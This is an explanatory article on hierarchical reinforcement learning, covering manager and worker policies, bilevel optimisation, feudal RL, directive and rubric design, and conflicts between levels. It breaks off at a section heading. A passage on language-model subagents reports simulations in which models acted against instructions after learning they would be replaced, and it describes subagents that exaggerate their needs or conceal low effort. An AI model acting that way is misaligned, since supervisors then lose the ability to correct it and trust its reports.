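# Hierarchical control of learned agents: conflicting objectives between levels and the terms that couple them

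## How one learned policy directs many others

In hierarchical control of learned agents, one learned decision-maker, the manager, directs a group of others, the workers. The manager sends each worker a directive, such as a place to reach, an amount to spend, a price to pay or a written brief, and only the workers act on the environment. Researchers have built such hierarchies for simulated soldiers clearing a building and for teams of agents hunting for objects. Some software now uses the same arrangement, with one language model, the orchestrator, assigning parts of a job to others, its subagents.

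During training, the manager receives a task reward, which measures success on the whole job. A worker usually receives a directive reward, which measures how well it followed its directive, and sometimes a local reward or penalty, such as one for energy use or collisions. Every worker can score well on its own rewards while the job goes badly. Much of the research therefore concerns coupling terms, which are additions to one level's objective, or constraints on it, that make that objective depend on the other level's result.

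### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. This loop is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

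A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In most modern systems it is a neural network, and learning adjusts the network's weights. The aim is to maximise the expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, define in a form equivalent to

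Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Many algorithms also learn a Q-value, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Q-learning, the oldest algorithm relevant here, moves each estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state.

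### One cycle of the hierarchy

In a system with one manager and n workers, the manager observes the state and issues a directive gᵢ to each worker i. The directives stay fixed for k steps. At each step, every worker picks an action based on its directive and what it can observe, and the environment responds to all the actions jointly. After k steps, the manager observes the new state and issues new directives.

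Each level learns from its own record. A worker's record has one entry per step, containing the state, the directive, the action, the directive reward and the next state. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on a simulated four-legged robot in which the directive was a target position and the directive reward was the negative of the robot's distance from it. The manager's record has one entry per k steps, containing the state at the start, the directive, the sum of the task rewards over the interval and the state at the end. With k = 10, the baseline in those experiments, a 300-step episode yields 300 entries for the worker and 30 for the manager. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure, in which each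 policy is updated to increase its own objective and no gradient passes between the two.

A fixed k is the simplest schedule. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) still uses one, with a low-level controller that steers each agent towards a waypoint for a set number of steps before the next waypoint arrives. The schedule can also depend on events. In *Room Clearance with Feudal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Charlesworth, Millea and colleagues (2021) trained a commander that directs several soldiers through a grid-world building. Each order tells a soldier to go through a particular door or to wait. The soldier receives +10 for completing the order, −10 for completing a different one and 0 otherwise. The commander issues new orders only when some soldier has finished, failed or run out of time, so it may give no orders or several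 on a given step.

A directive that changes too often fails to coordinate the workers, while one that stands too long keeps them following an instruction that no longer fits the situation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) calls both problems "temporal abstraction instability" and observes that an explicit two-level architecture does not prevent either. Training also has to control how long directives last.

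### The two-level problem

Write μ for the manager's policy and πᵢ for the policy of worker i. Let V be the expected task return and Uᵢ the expected return that worker i collects from its own rewards. The hierarchy poses this problem:

choose μ to maximise V(μ, b₁, …, bₙ),

where, for every worker i, the policy bᵢ is the πᵢ that maximises Uᵢ, given μ and the other workers' policies.

The second line makes the problem difficult because the manager cannot control the workers' policies directly. It can only choose directives, and each worker then behaves in whatever way maximises Uᵢ under those directives.

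Optimisation theorists call a problem like this bilevel, meaning that an outer problem has the solution of an inner problem as a constraint. Game theorists call it a Stackelberg game, in which the manager is a leader who moves first and the workers are followers who respond. Such problems also occur well outside robotics. In *Sequential Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Using Hierarchal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the upper policy decides how much of a budget to release at each stage and the lower policy decides what to spend it on. In *Dynamic Incentive Selection for Hierarchical Convex Model Predictive Control* (2025), an upper controller chooses its inputs under the constraint that each lower controller's inputs are optimal for itself, and it can add incentives to change the lower controllers' inputs.

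Solutions exist under fairly general conditions when the inner objective is strongly convex (for a maximiser, strongly concave), according to *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025). Roughly, this means the follower's objective curves enough to have a single best point. A neural network's return need not have this shape. With several workers, each one's best response also depends on what the others do, so the inner problem becomes a search for an equilibrium among them. Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, observe that most existing bilevel methods for reinforcement learning assume a single policy at the lower level. Their method handles opponents in a zero-sum game, but not the ordinary case of many workers whose interests partly overlap.

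In practice, then, most systems use an approximation. The followers usually learn a best response to the leader, while the leader treats the followers as part of its environment. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) extends this approach to any number of levels. While the followers are still learning, the same directive produces different behaviour over time, and while the leader is still learning, the directives it gives them keep changing. This non-stationarity undermines algorithms that assume a fixed environment.

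Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a manager and a single worker, both using Q-learning, converge to policies that are each optimal given the other. The proof requires finite sets of states, actions and goals, bounded rewards, and policies that keep exploring every option while becoming greedy in the limit. The most important condition is that the manager's learning steps shrink relative to the worker's, with their ratio approaching zero. The manager's policy then changes slowly enough for the worker to settle on its best response, so the manager in effect learns against a worker that is always close to that best response.

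In Manenti and Iannelli's grid-maze test, the manager and worker reached a steady reward after about 886 episodes and matched ordinary Q-learning. Speeding up the manager shortened training, but too fast a manager could miss the best policy. The limit point in their proof is both a Nash equilibrium (neither level gains by changing its policy alone) and a Stackelberg equilibrium (the leader has chosen the best policy given how the follower will react). They describe this as a special case. The two equilibria generally differ, and a leader that anticipates reactions can do better than one that takes current behaviour as given. The guarantee covers only lookup tables and a single worker, so it does not apply to most of the systems that people now train.

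### Feudal reinforcement learning

The manager-and-worker design dates to 1992, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* modelled a learning system on a feudal estate. Managers set tasks for the sub-managers below them and choose how to reward or punish them, while answering to managers of their own.

The first is reward hiding. A worker is rewarded for doing what its manager ordered, whether or not the order served a higher goal. If it fails to carry out the order, it earns nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's goal. This is useful early in training, when most orders are bad, because the worker can learn to carry out orders before the manager has learned which ones are worth giving.

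The other rule is information hiding. A manager observes the state only at the level of detail of its own choices, such as which quarter of the maze the agent is in rather than which square. It does not observe how its orders were broken down, and a worker does not observe the task its manager received from above. The manager does need a test for whether an order has succeeded and some measure of its cost.

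Dayan and Hinton tested their feudal system on a maze that they divided repeatedly into quarters, down to single squares. Each manager could order a move north, south, east or west at its own scale, or order a search within the current region. A level updated its Q-values only when the levels beneath had done as ordered, so that no manager learned from a success it had not directed. On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible orders. Later it learned much faster, and the same pattern appeared after they moved the goal. They did little to tune either system and advised care in reading the curves, so the experiment is best taken as a demonstration that the idea can work.

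They also acknowledged drawbacks. Each worker must learn to satisfy every order its manager might give, useful or not. A worker that knew the higher-level task could sometimes bypass its manager and take a shortcut. They worried more that the coarse view can leave out details that determine what happens next. The manager's problem is then no longer Markov and may have no good solution.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied the 1992 feudal scheme to deep networks and allowed the two levels separate discount factors, so the manager can give more weight to distant rewards than the worker does. The 1992 system had only one active worker at each level. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to many workers acting at once. The approach remains a reasonable starting point where the boundary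 between levels is clear, and *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) adopts it for that reason in environments with a fixed set of goals.

### Why separate the levels at all

A hierarchy is never necessary in a fully observed Markov decision process, because some flat policy, which chooses a basic action at every step, is always optimal. The case for separating levels therefore depends on what is practical to learn. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a badly chosen hierarchy can rule out the best behaviour. Finding a good hierarchy can also take more data and computation than solving the problem directly.

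The traditional argument for hierarchy is that it helps with long horizons, because a manager that decides every ten steps has a tenth as many decisions to credit or blame for a distant outcome. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than its popularity suggests. Nachum and colleagues took four tasks on which hierarchical agents did well and flat agents made almost no progress, and trained a flat agent on the experience that a hierarchical one had collected. On three of the four, the flat agent did about as well as the hierarchy, provided that its updates summed rewards over a few steps. Most of the advantage had come from exploration, since a robot that heads for a sequence of distant points sees far more of its environment than one that moves its joints at random. However, each task involved a single robot and a fully observed state, so the result has little bearing on hierarchies built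 to coordinate many agents.

The case for hierarchy is stronger with many agents, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially. Ten workers with five possible moves each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions at every step. Under a hierarchy, each worker chooses among only its own five moves. The manager can face the same problem if it has five possible directives for each worker, so designers have to simplify its choice. Charlesworth and colleagues had the commander give orders to one soldier at a time. In *HM3D-M3* (2026), where several agents search for several objects, a network scores every pairing of an agent with an object, and a standard matching procedure (the Hungarian algorithm) turns the scores into a one-to-one assignment. The system repeats this whenever an agent finds an object or falls idle, or when a new candidate comes into view. The upper level learns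 from an oracle with access to the objects' locations, and the lower level is a frozen navigation policy, so the separation also lets engineers train the two levels by quite different methods.

Another reason to separate the commander from the soldiers is that neither has to process information only the other needs. In the room-clearance task, a soldier sees the layout of its own room and its current order. The commander sees which rooms are clear and where everyone is, and doesn't need to know about the furniture. Neither could easily do the other's job with the information it has.

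### Two machines and one power supply

A small example is enough to show most of the conflicts between levels. Two machines share a power supply of 8 units. If machine i draws xᵢ units, it produces a value of

aᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2, with a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 6.

The machines are the workers, and the manager's task reward is the total value. The manager issues one directive to each machine, each machine draws power once, and the episode ends.

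The manager's problem is to maximise 10x₁ − x₁²/2 + 6x₂ − x₂²/2 subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8, with neither amount negative. A little extra power is worth 10 − x₁ per unit to machine 1 and 6 − x₂ per unit to machine 2. If those two figures differ, moving some power to the machine with the higher one raises the total, so at the best split they must be equal:

10 − x₁ = 6 − x₂, which gives x₁ − x₂ = 4.

Both figures are still positive when the supply runs out, so the best plan uses all 8 units. Setting them equal, with x₁ + x₂ = 8, gives x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 2. At this split, extra power would add 4 per unit to either machine's output. Machine 1 produces 60 − 18 = 42 and machine 2 produces 12 − 2 = 10, for a total of 52.

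Substituting x₂ = 8 − x₁ gives a total of 52 − (x₁ − 6)². The total is highest, at 52, when x₁ = 6, and drops to 48 with either an even split of 4 and 4 or everything given to machine 1. A manager without the values of a₁ and a₂ could still find the optimum by trying different allotments and recording the totals, as long as each machine drew exactly its allotment.

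## What a directive says and how it becomes a reward

An allotment changes what a machine does only if the machine's reward depends on it, and the same number can enter the reward in different ways. Suppose the manager sends machine 1 the number 6. If the number is a target, the directive reward could be −|x₁ − 6|, which is highest when the machine draws exactly 6 units. If it is a limit, the reward could be the machine's own output, 10x₁ − x₁²/2, minus a large penalty for drawing more than 6. The machine would again draw 6 units, because its output is still rising at that point.

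A target and a limit produce different results when the manager makes a mistake. Suppose the supply were larger and the manager allotted 12 units to machine 1. With a target, the machine would draw all 12 and produce 48, whereas with a limit it would stop at 10, where its output peaks at 50, and leave 2 units unused. The limit works better in this case because it leaves the final decision to the machine, whose reward reflects its own output. A stricter directive gives the manager more control, but it also makes the result depend more on the manager being right.

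### Target states

The most literal kind of directive is a state for the worker to reach. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a widely used system of this kind, HIRO, in which the manager picks a new target every c steps and a fixed formula converts the worker's distance from it into a reward. As *SHIRO* (2022) sets it out, the formula is

r = −‖s + g − s′‖,

where s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it and g is the change that the manager asked for. A robot at (0, 0) with the directive (3, 4) should end up at the point (3, 4). If its first step takes it to (1, 1), its reward is −√(2² + 3²), or about −3.6. The directive then becomes (2, 3), so the destination stays where it was.

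The worker observes its current state and the change it still has to make. The directive does not specify the route or limit what the robot damages or uses up on the way, though a local reward may.

This form also needs coordinates in which distance reflects progress toward the target. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that HIRO's published code performed poorly on robots with simulated range sensors unless the robots also knew their true position. HIRO originally used only the position part of the observation as its target, and *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it did much worse when the observations were images. A slight turn can change almost every pixel in a robot's camera image, so the distance between two images is a poor measure of progress.

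Another problem is that the manager's old records go out of date as the worker improves. A target that once sent the robot into a wall may now take it through a door. HIRO corrects for this by replacing the target in an old record with one that would make the current worker behave as the earlier worker did.

### Directions in a learned space

Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, did without ready-made coordinates by having the manager learn its own. A network compresses each game screen into a vector sₜ, and the manager outputs a direction gₜ in the same space. The worker's directive reward is

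rₜ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, c.

Each term compares the direction the state has moved over the past i steps with the direction the manager gave i steps ago. The cosine is 1 if the two match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the experiments, c was 10.

The worker observes the screen and the sum of the recent directions. A learned projection reduces this sum to 16 numbers. The projection has no constant term, so the worker cannot learn to ignore the directive by replacing it with a fixed input.

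The manager learns from its advantage, which is the return it received minus the return it had predicted. If the advantage is positive, the update turns gₜ towards the direction in which the state actually moved over the next c steps, and if it is negative, away from that direction. A simpler method is to train both levels as one network, with the manager learning from gradients passed back through the worker. This version scored much lower, and it makes the manager's output an internal signal with no particular meaning.

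Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to fixed targets because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. A single direction, such as "swim up for air" in the submarine game Seaquest, can also be useful in many states. Fixed targets did significantly worse in their tests on Atari games.

They also relaxed Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding. Their worker maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is its return from the task reward, Rᴵ is its return from the directive reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A worker trained on the directive reward alone did better than the other altered versions but worse than the full system. Including the task reward helps the worker learn while its directives are still poor. It also gives the worker an incentive to depart from a directive when the task reward at stake outweighs the directive reward.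 The best balance varied by game. A high α was associated with high scores in Gravitar and Amidar, while a lower one was sometimes best in other games.

On Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are very rare, the full system solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat network of similar size needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room. The flat network did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien, where looking far ahead seems to matter less. These results come from learning curves that average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show how each method performs when well tuned.

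The cosine ignores length, so a worker that moves the state slightly in the right direction receives the same reward as one that moves it a long way. Directions are also hard for people to interpret. To work out what they meant, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched for the later screens that best matched each direction, and in Montezuma's Revenge two of the matches were a ladder and a key. The design is now used mainly as a baseline. *HERAKLES* (2025) compares against a version in which a language model supplies the goal vectors so that the agent can handle goals it did not meet in training.

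### Resource limits

A resource limit caps how much a worker uses, regardless of what it achieves. The worker observes its allowance and, if the limit covers several steps, how much remains. Scoring compliance only requires measuring the worker's usage. For example, machine 2 complies with a limit of 2 units whenever x₂ ≤ 2.

A worker can comply with a limit on a resource by using none of it, so the limit has to come with some other reward that makes the resource worth using. The limit doesn't specify what the worker should use the resource for. A system can enforce it with a penalty, a price or a hard cut-off. Ahilan and Dayan suggested that a manager might learn to allocate money, computation or communication bandwidth, but they left this to future work and used targets in their own system.

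### Messages that select a reward function

Ahilan and Dayan gave their manager a short list of messages, each of which gives the worker a different reward function. In a room with three objects, the manager has three messages, and each sets the worker's reward to minus the worker's distance from one of the objects. The worker can calculate this reward itself from the message and its own observations.

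A one-move game illustrates the idea. A manager and a worker each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. There are two equally good outcomes, so the players can easily fail to coordinate. Suppose the manager first sends a message that makes A worth 1 to the worker and B worth 0. The worker's best choice is then A whatever the manager does, so the manager chooses B and receives 1.

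Ahilan and Dayan's main experiment used a task called Cooperative Communication. A listener has to move to one of several coloured landmarks on a plane without knowing which one is correct. A speaker knows the correct landmark's colour but cannot move and cannot see the listener. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager and the listener the worker. The speaker's reward was minus the listener's distance from the correct landmark, while the listener's was minus its distance from the landmark the speaker named.

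Only the listener learned during the first 10,000 episodes. The speaker had not yet learned to prefer any message, so it used them all about equally and the listener practised going to every landmark. Without this stage, the speaker might stop using a message because the untrained listener had failed to follow it. Both agents learned after that. The speaker had to keep each message for eight steps of a 25-step episode. In the version with 12 landmarks, the speaker eventually named the correct one every time.

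Ahilan and Dayan compared the hierarchy with two methods in which the speaker and listeners shared the task reward. With DDPG, each agent learns from its own observations and actions. With MADDPG, each agent's critic, a network that estimates returns during training, also receives every other agent's observations and actions. The hierarchy used DDPG, so it lacked that extra information. The table gives the average reward per listener after 100,000 episodes, and figures closer to zero are better. The last column is for an agent that moves to the centre of the landmarks.

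| Listeners | Landmarks | Hierarchy | MADDPG | DDPG | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener and three landmarks, MADDPG reached its final performance in less than half the time, and the hierarchy had no advantage. Its advantage emerged as the task grew. With ten listeners, the hierarchy scored −8.96 and was still improving, while both other methods did worse than moving to the centre.

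The ten-listener figure for MADDPG comes from three runs rather than the usual ten. MADDPG's listeners trained separate networks, while those in the hierarchy shared one. Sharing probably does not explain the gap, since the DDPG listeners also shared a network and still failed. Later work has refined MADDPG. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), for example, describes how to relabel the messages in stored experience before the agents learn from it.

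A more important qualification is that Ahilan and Dayan chose which agent would be the manager and wrote the mapping from messages to rewards by hand. From the first episode, the listener's reward therefore gave each message the meaning the task required. Under MADDPG, the agents had to invent a code and learn to use it at the same time. The experiment shows that a good set of directives makes coordination much easier to learn, but it doesn't show how to find such a set. Ahilan and Dayan likewise limit their conclusion to cases where the manager has an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

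### Why the manager must repeat itself

The gain also depended on how long each message lasted. When the speaker could change its message at every step in the 12-landmark task, the hierarchy did only about as well as MADDPG. It did much better when the speaker had to send each message twice in a row.

Early in training, the speaker chooses messages almost at random. If the target changes at every step, the listener cannot get close to any landmark before its reward switches to another. It would do reasonably well by staying near the middle, whatever the message, but then every message has much the same effect and the speaker cannot learn which one to send. If the speaker holds each message for several steps, the listener has time to make progress, and its movements start to depend on the message.

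Repetition made almost no difference to MADDPG, whose messages do not set any agent's reward. Pretraining mattered less than repetition. Without pretraining, the hierarchy learned more slowly but still beat both alternatives.

### Directives alongside a local reward

In a second task, three listeners had to cover three green landmarks and ignore three blue decoys. Only the speaker could see the colours. The listeners were large, and each lost 1 point whenever it collided. Ahilan and Dayan applied these penalties to the workers alone, so the manager's reward depended only on the task.

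After training, the hierarchy covered more than twice as many targets by the end of an episode as MADDPG. Agents trained with MADDPG and DDPG collided more than four times as often as agents in the hierarchy. Some of that difference may come from the penalties, because under those two methods every agent was penalized for every collision. An agent learns to avoid collisions more easily when it is penalized only for its own.

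The manager also learned to use differences between its workers. Ahilan and Dayan made one listener lighter, and therefore faster, than the other two, and tested the system with two targets nearby and one far away. The manager sent the fast listener to the far target every time. It had learned from experience which assignments worked, without any rule about speed written into the directives.

### From written instructions to reward code

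Language models can now write some of the reward functions that Ahilan and Dayan wrote by hand. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to turn a person's description of how an agent should behave into code for two extra rewards, one for each level. The manager still directs the worker by choosing from a fixed list of subtasks, such as picking up an egg.

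The worker's extra reward depends on the state, its action and its current subtask, while the manager's depends on the state, the subtask it chooses and the previous one. In a simulated kitchen, one instruction was to alternate between apples and eggs when moving them to the sink. The best next item depends on the last one, which the state does not record. Qian and colleagues prove that a flat reward, which depends only on state and action, cannot express some instructions of this kind. Another instruction was to stay away from a stool, but only while fetching or delivering an egg. A reward that depends on the current subtask can penalize being near the stool for the whole journey. The flat rewards that GPT-4o wrote applied the penalty only at the moment of pickup or drop-off, so the agent did not learn to avoid the stool.

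They generated 24 candidate rewards for each setting, discarded those with invalid code and trained agents on the rest. Among the agents that completed the task, they counted how many followed the instruction about the order of subtasks as well as possible. In the apple-and-egg task, 87.5% of agents with two-level rewards did so, compared with none of those with flat rewards. In a rescue task where the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting another, the figures were 77% with two-level rewards and 12.5% with flat rewards.

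A salad-making task better shows the practical benefit, because a flat reward could in principle express the required chopping order. Only one flat candidate followed that order, or 10% of those that completed the task, compared with 93% with two-level rewards. With two levels, the language model could refer directly to a subtask called "chop onion" instead of working out from coordinates what the agent was chopping. Fifteen viewers agreed with the automatic scores, rating the agents' chopping order 4.47 out of 5 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with flat ones.

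These scores leave out every agent that failed the task. The two-level method's prompts also gave separate instructions for each level, while the flat method's prompt gave one combined description. Some of the two-level method's advantage may therefore come from a person having already divided the instructions.

### Rubrics as directives

A worker that is itself a language model can read a written brief directly, but the brief does not produce a score, so someone has to add a judge. A brief also leaves out whatever its writer took for granted, and subagents sometimes drop constraints that it does include. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria, addresses the scoring problem by serving as both the brief and the marking scheme.

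In the system that Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, describe, the manager first asks a stakeholder, the person who wants the work done, a few questions. It then writes a rubric of criteria cⱼ with weights wⱼ that add up to 1. For each criterion, a piece of code or a language-model judge gives the output a mark νⱼ between 0 and 1. The total score is

û = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + … + wₘνₘ.

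The worker receives the rubric as part of its prompt, and its weights never change. Only the manager is trained, and its reward is the stakeholder's rating of the worker's output minus small penalties for asking questions and running the checks. Rubrics can therefore steer commercial models that the manager's owner cannot retrain.

Masters and colleagues used 219 office tasks from the GDPVal benchmark, with 44 held back for testing. They used rubrics written by human experts in place of a live stakeholder, so an output's "true" score is its score on the expert rubric. With one attempt per task, workers averaged 0.58 with no rubric, 0.62 with a rubric from the trained manager and 0.70 with the expert rubric. With eight attempts, the averages were 0.58, 0.74 and 0.81. The expert figures are an upper bound, since those workers could see the rubric used to score them.

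The trained manager's rubric added only 0.04 to the score of a single attempt, and scores in that condition varied widely. Most of the gain came with eight attempts, which the system also ranked using the rubric. This suggests the rubrics were more useful for choosing between finished attempts than for guiding the worker. In their appendix, however, Masters and colleagues define the main measure as the highest true score among the attempts, which would count the best attempt regardless of how the rubric ranked it. They also identify the worker as GPT-5 in the appendix but as Qwen-3 when discussing the no-rubric baseline. Each test had one worker, so the results don't show whether a rubric can coordinate several.

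Adding up marks sets implicit trade-offs between criteria. One of the expert rubrics, for a healthcare financial report, gives 20 points out of 100 for revenue totals that match the source, 10 for a professional tone and 10 for actionable recommendations. A report with the wrong revenue can still score 80, and so can an accurate one with poor tone and no useful recommendations. Few stakeholders would consider these equally good, but a worker that aims for the highest score has no reason to prefer either. Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in their training stops the manager from learning criteria that merely correlate with good work.

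Automatic checks catch only some of these faults. *AdaRubric* (2026) has a language model write a rubric for each task, by default with five criteria, each with five levels of achievement. It then checks that the criteria do not overlap, that the weights add up to 1 and that every level has a description. A rubric can pass all three checks and still omit the most important criterion.

Other systems revise the rubric while the worker is learning. *ARCO* (2026) trains the worker's policy together with a model that writes criteria for each step and scores the policy against them. This can keep the criteria relevant as the worker improves, but the changing scoring rule is another source of non-stationarity. *AMARIS* (2026) lets a language model add, delete and reweight criteria during training, but keeps one core set fixed to stop the worker's policy from drifting too far.

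## Why the two levels end up wanting different things

Without directives, each machine would draw power until its own output peaked, at 10 units for machine 1 and 6 for machine 2. Together they would draw 16 units, but the supply is only 8. If machine 1 draws first, it takes all 8 units and the total output is 48. If machine 2 draws first, it takes 6 units and leaves 2, and the total is 36. The manager gives 6 units to machine 1 and 2 to machine 2, which produces 52. The totals are lower without the manager even though both machines work properly, because neither machine's reward includes the output that the other loses.

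This kind of harm between workers is one of six sources of conflict in a hierarchy. The others are local rewards, a directive reward that only approximates the task, information the manager lacks, directives workers cannot follow, and a manager whose reward is wrong. Each needs a different fix, but most of them lower the task return, so the return alone is rarely enough to identify the cause.

### Local rewards and harm between workers

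The simplest way to test whether one worker harms another is to run the affected worker alone. Machine 2 produces 18 when it has the supply to itself and nothing when machine 1 draws first, although its reward and abilities are the same in both cases. Directives do not always prevent such harm, since two robots may each have a sensible directive that sends them through the same narrow doorway. Ahilan and Dayan accept that giving workers different rewards introduces some competition, but add that competition can be useful, as when two neural networks improve by training against each other.

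A local reward can pull a worker away from its directive even when no other worker is involved. Suppose machine 1 receives a reward of −|x₁ − 6| for following its allotment of 6 units, minus a wear penalty of c for every unit it draws. Below 6, each extra unit adds 1 to the directive reward and c to the penalty. The machine therefore draws all 6 units if c is less than 1 and none if c is more than 1, so a small rise in the penalty can end compliance. If the directive reward were −(x₁ − 6)²/2, the machine would draw 6 − c units, and its shortfall would grow gradually with c. In either case, any miss is a shortfall, because drawing less reduces the penalty, and the machine complies again if an engineer removes the penalty.

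*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) formally models a manager directing people and AI agents, and gives each worker its own reward, such as one for finishing its assigned tasks on time. A worker may then put those tasks ahead of the whole workflow. For example, it might meet its deadline by handing over a report with an error that delays the next worker by a day. Giving all the agents the same reward would make the problem purely cooperative and remove the conflicts described so far, but the agents could still lack information or pursue a shared reward that was wrong.

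A worker built from a language model may also have goals that nobody specified as a reward. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that supervisors should expect this. They cite simulations in which models acted against their instructions after learning they were about to be replaced. Those experiments show that such a conflict is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs in a subagent's routine work.

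### A directive reward that misses the task

A worker can also follow its directive perfectly and still do the wrong thing. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) describes a robot that must get from a room on the left to a goal in a room on the right in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms. The first subtask is to leave the left room, and its directive reward is the same for both doors, so the robot learns to take the nearer one. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one, so taking the nearer door can make the whole trip longer.

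Suppose the robot starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one. It leaves by the lower door, for a total cost of 8, when the total through the upper door would have been 6. More training will not help, because the robot has already found the best policy for the reward it was given. This fault can be recognized when the directive reward has reached its maximum but the task return stays below what the system could achieve.

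Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask, considered by itself, is solved as well as possible given how the subtasks below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns a higher overall return. The robot's policy is only recursively optimal. Dietterich accepts this weaker standard because it lets a subtask be learned once, without considering what comes next, and reused elsewhere.

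In this example, adding −2 to the directive reward at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would make the two standards agree. But the designer has to know those values, which depend on the solution to the rest of the task. An earlier method by Dean and Lin starts with guesses and revises them after solving the whole hierarchy. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and may take as long as a flat method.

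A badly defined end condition for a subtask can cause worse problems. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, where its subtask is to leave again. It can loop forever while completing every subtask. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and warned that they can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

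### What workers know and the manager does not

Machine 1 may be the only part of the system that can detect when one of its bearings has worn out. A manager without that information will keep issuing allotments suited to a healthy machine. Giving the manager the worker's observations directly tests for this problem. If its directives improve, missing information was at least part of the cause.

Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why language-model subagents hold information that their supervisor lacks. Each subagent works within a limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and what it reads stays private unless the subagent passes it on. The supervisor usually does not see the subagent's reasoning either, and an explanation written afterwards may not match that reasoning. Even someone with access to the subagent's weights cannot easily work out from them what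 it will do.

They argue that this asymmetry causes no trouble in itself if the agents' incentives are fully aligned, because the agents then report truthfully. That seems too optimistic, because a truthful subagent still has to summarise and may leave out a detail without realising that the supervisor needs it. The context limits that make information private also restrict how much of it a subagent can pass on. A dishonest subagent may also exaggerate its needs to gain resources or conceal how little effort it has made.

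### Directives that workers cannot follow

A robot that covers 3 metres in ten steps cannot reach a target 5 metres away in that time. Directives that are each feasible alone can also be impossible together, as when the manager allots 6 units to one machine and 4 to the other from a supply of 8.

Impossible directives are hard for the manager to detect during training. Kreidieh and colleagues point out that when a goal leads to a poor result, the manager cannot distinguish a bad goal from one the worker has not yet learned to reach. Ahilan and Dayan therefore trained their listener before their speaker.

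Directives may also change faster than a worker can learn to follow them, as they did in the same task when the speaker could change its message at every step. An engineer can distinguish this problem from infeasible directives by freezing the manager's policy and continuing to train the worker. If compliance improves, the directives were probably changing too fast or the worker needed more practice. If compliance stays low, and the worker has no local reward and no other workers interfere with it, the directives are probably infeasible.

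Feasibility can also vary by degree. A robot might reach a target on average but stop well short of it on some attempts and overshoot on others. This is a serious problem in a task with several stages, such as walking to a block, pushing it aside and continuing to a goal, because a poor approach can spoil the push. *S3* (2026) therefore rewards the manager for picking targets that the worker can reach precisely. This is one of several remedies that make the manager account for its workers' abilities.

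### A wrong reward for the manager

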